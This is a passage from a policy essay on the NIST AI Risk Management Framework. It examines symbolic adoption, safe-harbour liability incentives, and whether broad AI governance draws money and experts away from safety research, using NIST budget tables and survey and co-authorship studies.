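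Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review a good deal of research that supports this view of management standards. In one study of 136 businesses in five European countries, a better corporate image was among the top reasons for adopting a certified safety system. If the theory is right, companies under the most suspicion will be the keenest to adopt, which is another possible explanation for the pattern in Spain.

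A company could easily adopt the AI RMF without changing its behaviour. Simons and Broniatowski point out that the visible parts of adoption, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are also the easiest. The parts that change behaviour, like restricting how people use a system or delaying its release, cost money and make enemies. An outsider will have trouble telling whether a company has done these harder things or only the easy ones.

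Defenders of frameworks can reply that practices adopted for show may become useful later. If a supplier announces a serious flaw in its model, a bank with an inventory can find every product that uses the model in an hour, whatever its reasons for making the inventory. A risk officer hired to impress a regulator may still push persistently for problems to be fixed. The Bangladeshi factories also set up their committees under outside pressure, and the better-managed factories became safer.

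McKinsey's survey adds little support for this reply. Organisations that gave clear ownership of responsible AI to a governance role or an audit and ethics team averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly accountable. The scale measures governance practices, and naming an owner is very nearly one of them, so the correlation is weak evidence that ownership reduces harm.

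The Medicare breach shows both sides. OpenAI's email sat unread in the inbox for security tips, but without that inbox the email might have taken longer to reach someone who could confirm the flaw.

Forms sometimes work, and the Bangladeshi results suggest that they need both outside pressure and competent management to do so. A more direct way to check whether a company's process works is to look at its decisions. If its review committee has approved all 200 systems it has seen, without conditions, then either the engineers fix everything beforehand or the review changes nothing. An auditor could find out which by asking to see the changes that engineers made in the weeks before each review.

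### Safe harbours and reasonable care

Legislators can encourage companies to adopt a framework by offering a safe harbour, which protects those that follow a named standard from some liability. For example, according to Fryc, Texas's AI law gives developers and deployers an affirmative defence if they comply with the AI RMF or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Colorado's original AI Act offered a defence and also required companies that deploy AI to have a risk-management programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar. A state working group then dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revisions. A company that had adopted the AI RMF only because of the Act would have had no reason to continue once Colorado repealed the law.

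Whether a safe harbour reduces risk depends on what a company has to do to qualify. Suppose a lender expects to pay $10 million a year in damages for harm from its AI systems. Serious testing would cost $2 million a year and prevent 40% of the harm, saving $4 million in damages, so the lender tests. Now suppose a new law lets it avoid 80% of its liability by completing a framework's paperwork. Its expected damages fall to $2 million, and testing would save only $800,000. The lender stops testing, which leaves its customers less safe than they were before the law.

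If the lender has to test to qualify, the result reverses. Testing then brings $8 million of protection as well as preventing harm, so it is well worth the $2 million it costs.

Compliance with the AI RMF is hard to judge because the framework has no certificate and lets users choose their own outcomes. A Texas court will have to decide what compliance means. A strict judge could ask for the demonstration of safety in Measure 2.6, while a lenient one might accept written policies alone.

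Some pending bills are more demanding, at least for developers. Fryc describes proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect a developer from product liability claims only if it tests and audits its system and gives the state's attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would include red-teaming results and the steps taken to reduce the risks found. Companies that deploy AI would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards. To qualify, the supplier of a loan model would have to test it, while the bank that uses it could rely mostly on documents.

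Frameworks can also matter in court without any statute. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and Fryc reports that many American courts accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care means. In strict liability cases, where a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, most courts also consider such standards, though a minority of states do not. Fryc thinks that following a widely adopted standard could settle most strict liability cases about AI. This looks too confident, given that under one of the negligence rulings Fryc quotes, advisory guidelines are admissible but "not conclusive".

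Courts have also punished companies that followed the standards. Fryc lists three cases, all about punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, another knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it, and a third had knowingly put people at risk. A judge who reasons this way about AI would consider what the company knew and did, not just its policies.

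Documentation has a mixed effect. Once a bank's engineers record that its model wrongly refuses too many people, ignoring the problem becomes expensive because a jury could see the record. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the bank to fix the model, or advise the engineers to stop looking for problems. A safe harbour that requires testing removes the second option. Legislators could also limit it to companies that can show a test result and the decision it changed, although some companies would then make a few trivial changes just to qualify.

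## Whether broad governance draws resources away from safety research

A lender that completes a framework's paperwork and stops testing its models has moved its own resources away from safety. The displacement argument makes a similar claim about AI risk as a whole. It has three premises:

1. The money, staff and political attention available for AI risk are fixed, so broad governance can grow only if something else shrinks.
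2. Compliance staff and safety researchers can replace each other, so safety research is what shrinks.
3. The lost research would have prevented more harm than the governance does.

The argument can survive with weaker premises. Suppose a fraction f of each dollar for broad governance comes out of safety research. Let r be the harm that a dollar of research prevents, and g the harm that a dollar of governance prevents. Broad governance then does more harm than good if

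f × r > g

Suppose each dollar spent on governance takes f dollars away from research. If f is 1, governance does net damage when research is more valuable per dollar. If f is 0.2, research has to be more than five times as valuable for that to happen. If a framework attracts new money to research, f is negative, and governance can't do net damage unless it is harmful in itself.

Comparing an organisation's budgets from before and after it adopted a framework would help to estimate f, especially alongside budgets from similar organisations that didn't adopt one. Staff records would show whether the people who write AI policies used to run tests, or could have run them. Estimating r and g is much harder, because nobody has measured how much harm the AI RMF prevents, and research on rare catastrophes may take years to yield benefits.

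The cause of a cut in safety research is easy to get wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse of the displacement argument, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each supposed effect of this talk, the paper examines whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. One supposed effect is more investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Similarly, a company that cuts its safety team in the year it adopts a framework might be doing so because it is losing money.

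The opposite argument is that a broad framework helps safety teams by giving them more standing when they want to delay a launch, a vocabulary they share with lawyers and managers, and customers for their tests.

### NIST's budget

NIST is responsible for both the AI RMF and CAISI, so if displacement is common, it should be fairly easy to find there. The table gives figures in millions of dollars from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

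| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11 | 27 | +145% |
| Other AI work | 45 | 46 | +2% |
| Quantum science | 90 | 62 | −31% |
| Biotechnology | 57 | 38 | −34% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88 | 85 | −3% |

NIST asked for 34 new AI posts, all to expand CAISI. They include five scientists to evaluate AI systems and two senior specialists in cyber offence. Only five are for managers, analysts or administrators. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

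CAISI and NIST's other AI work would therefore not grow at each other's expense. CAISI's most likely competitors for resources are quantum science and biotechnology, but even that competition is doubtful, because NIST proposed cutting about $145 million across its laboratory programmes, nine times the increase for CAISI.

These figures are a request, and Congress decides what NIST gets. NIST also puts all its AI work on one budget line, so the cost of the AI RMF isn't visible. FAS's *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills* gives the closest figure, a House proposal of $15 million for AI standards and the risk framework together. The "other AI work" in the table also includes technical research, so the $45 million can't all be counted as spending on paperwork.

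CAISI is short of money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work the AI Action Plan assigns it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

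The committee approved the bill along with others on AI education, data centres and the origin of digital content. Broad and narrow measures did not compete for its votes, at least that day, though time on the House floor is scarcer.

CAISI has problems besides money. It has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. These problems could damage safety research far more than the AI RMF does, and they have no obvious connection with the framework.

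### Separate programmes at one agency

NIST's slides from March 2026 mostly suggest that CAISI's technical work had little to do with the AI RMF, rather than growing out of it or competing with it. They show CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory as separate programmes, each with its own focus areas. NIST also matches most of CAISI's work to instructions in the AI Action Plan, which treats revising the AI RMF as a separate task.

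CAISI evaluates models' skills in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it leads a task force on national security tests whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. It also publishes technical guidance. AI 800-2, a draft on automated evaluations, covers how to make results valid and reproducible, and AI 800-3 covers statistical models for analysing them. An evaluator could use both documents without having read the AI RMF.

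The centre also had separate origins. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model for such institutes to Britain, which set up a task force on advanced AI in 2023 and later turned it into an institute. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, ten months after NIST published the AI RMF. So having a broad framework didn't stop the government from creating a narrow technical body, although it started with only $10 million and about a dozen staff.

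Araujo and colleagues also report that some analysts criticised the new institutes for specialising too much and potentially neglecting fairness and bias. Others thought the institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies. Critics of the AI RMF, by contrast, usually complain that it is too broad.

The two programmes could still compete for senior managers' time, since the AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 of its actions. But the plan created much of that workload, and the Information Technology Laboratory evaluates generative AI in text, images, video and code as well as writing frameworks. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported another NIST programme, which grades models' performance using data that only NIST provides.

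### Headlines about extinction

Political attention is harder to measure than money, and the best experiments on it test the reverse of the displacement argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Three online survey experiments in 2024 included 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, some read about immediate harms, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, all participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

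The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
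| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study didn't replicate it. Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction without reliably making them less worried about anything else.

The displacement argument depends on whether hearing about bias and privacy makes people care less about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, and the study's data are public, so another researcher could analyse this effect in detail. If concern about catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about immediate harms, the reverse probably doesn't happen either, but this is a guess.

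Even a clear result would have limited value, because a person can worry more about two things at once, but an official who spends an extra day on one has a day less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

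### Ethics and safety researchers

If money moved from broad governance to safety research, some of the people doing the new research might come from AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and transparency. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together.

One study collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, covered both.

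Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the category labels at random.

The separation is real but easy to exaggerate, since about half of the authors in the network had published work with keywords from both fields. The paper also emphasises that few people connect the two sides, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network and would appear in almost any division of these authors.

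This gives some reason to doubt that ethics and safety researchers can easily replace each other. A specialist in fair lending would need time to learn how to attack an AI agent. However, Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship also doesn't show who could change fields or which groups compete for the same grants. Most compliance staff aren't academics, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

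The findings also raise a problem for the opposite argument. If the AI RMF had given both fields a common vocabulary, we might expect more collaboration between them. Comparing collaborations before and after January 2023 would be a reasonable first check, though the release of ChatGPT two months earlier would make the result hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that would require a model to resist attacks on its safeguards and treat groups fairly at the same time. Both qualities are goals of the AI RMF, so an organisation that follows it would find such a test useful.

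### What safety advocates did

When NIST was drafting the AI RMF, some people who were worried about catastrophic risk urged AI safety organisations to send comments. Anthony Barrett, who led the Berkeley guidance on catastrophic risk, replied to one such appeal in 2022, saying that the framework and related standards were his main focus and offering to talk with anyone else preparing comments.

The Future of Life Institute, which had also commented on the drafts, praised the finished framework in 2023 as a "global public good". It suggested ways to get organisations to use the framework, such as better insurance terms, preference in government purchasing and a requirement for papers at leading AI conferences. These advocates evidently saw the framework as an opportunity to advance their concerns.

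In Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024), Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited the AI RMF as a clear example of NIST's "outstanding track record" in arguing that the agency needed more funding. At the time, four senators were seeking $10 million for the new safety institute.

In April 2026 a group of 26 organisations made a similar case to House appropriators in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the safety research group FAR.AI, UC Berkeley and the software company Workday. They cited widespread adoption of the AI RMF as evidence that NIST could provide useful tools, and asked for more money for NIST's AI work, including CAISI.

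This is the best evidence for the opposite argument, at least on standing, but it is fairly weak. Lobbyists cite whatever might help, and nothing shows that the framework changed a legislator's mind. Even if the AI RMF impressed Congress, that didn't protect NIST's budget. The safety institute received its first $10 million in fiscal 2024, but according to ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10% that year, which caused serious problems for its AI work.

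The advocates' work also took up expert time. While Barrett was working on NIST's drafts, he couldn't work on something else, though the alternative might have been other policy work rather than laboratory research, and he presumably thought the drafts were worth it. Expert time is the resource that is most plausibly fixed, at least in the short run, because Congress can double a budget in a year but training a specialist in biological risk takes much longer.

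### Which premises hold up

NIST's AI budget grew from $51 million in 2025 to $56 million in 2026, so the agency was not dividing a fixed pool of money. This growth doesn't prove that the AI RMF helped, since rapid progress in AI could have increased spending on everything related to it. Companies rarely publish separate spending figures for governance and safety research, so it is unknown whether they fund both from a fixed pool.

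Whether governance work takes resources from safety research probably depends on the organisation. If a bank dissolved its AI risk committee, it wouldn't spend the savings on alignment researchers. At an AI developer, the engineer who fills in the framework's documents might otherwise be testing the model by attacking it. If eight such engineers each spend ten hours of a forty-hour week on documents, the developer loses the equivalent of two full-time testers. Some of those hours may still help safety work, for example if writing down a test's limits reveals a gap in it.

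The premise about relative value is untested. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years will think research is far more than five times as valuable as governance, while someone who mainly worries about unfair loan decisions may think it is worth less. Budget figures can't settle that disagreement, but they could show how much safety work it affects. A developer could record for a year how many hours its safety engineers spend on framework documents, which tests they postpone as a result, and which tests they run only because the framework called for them.
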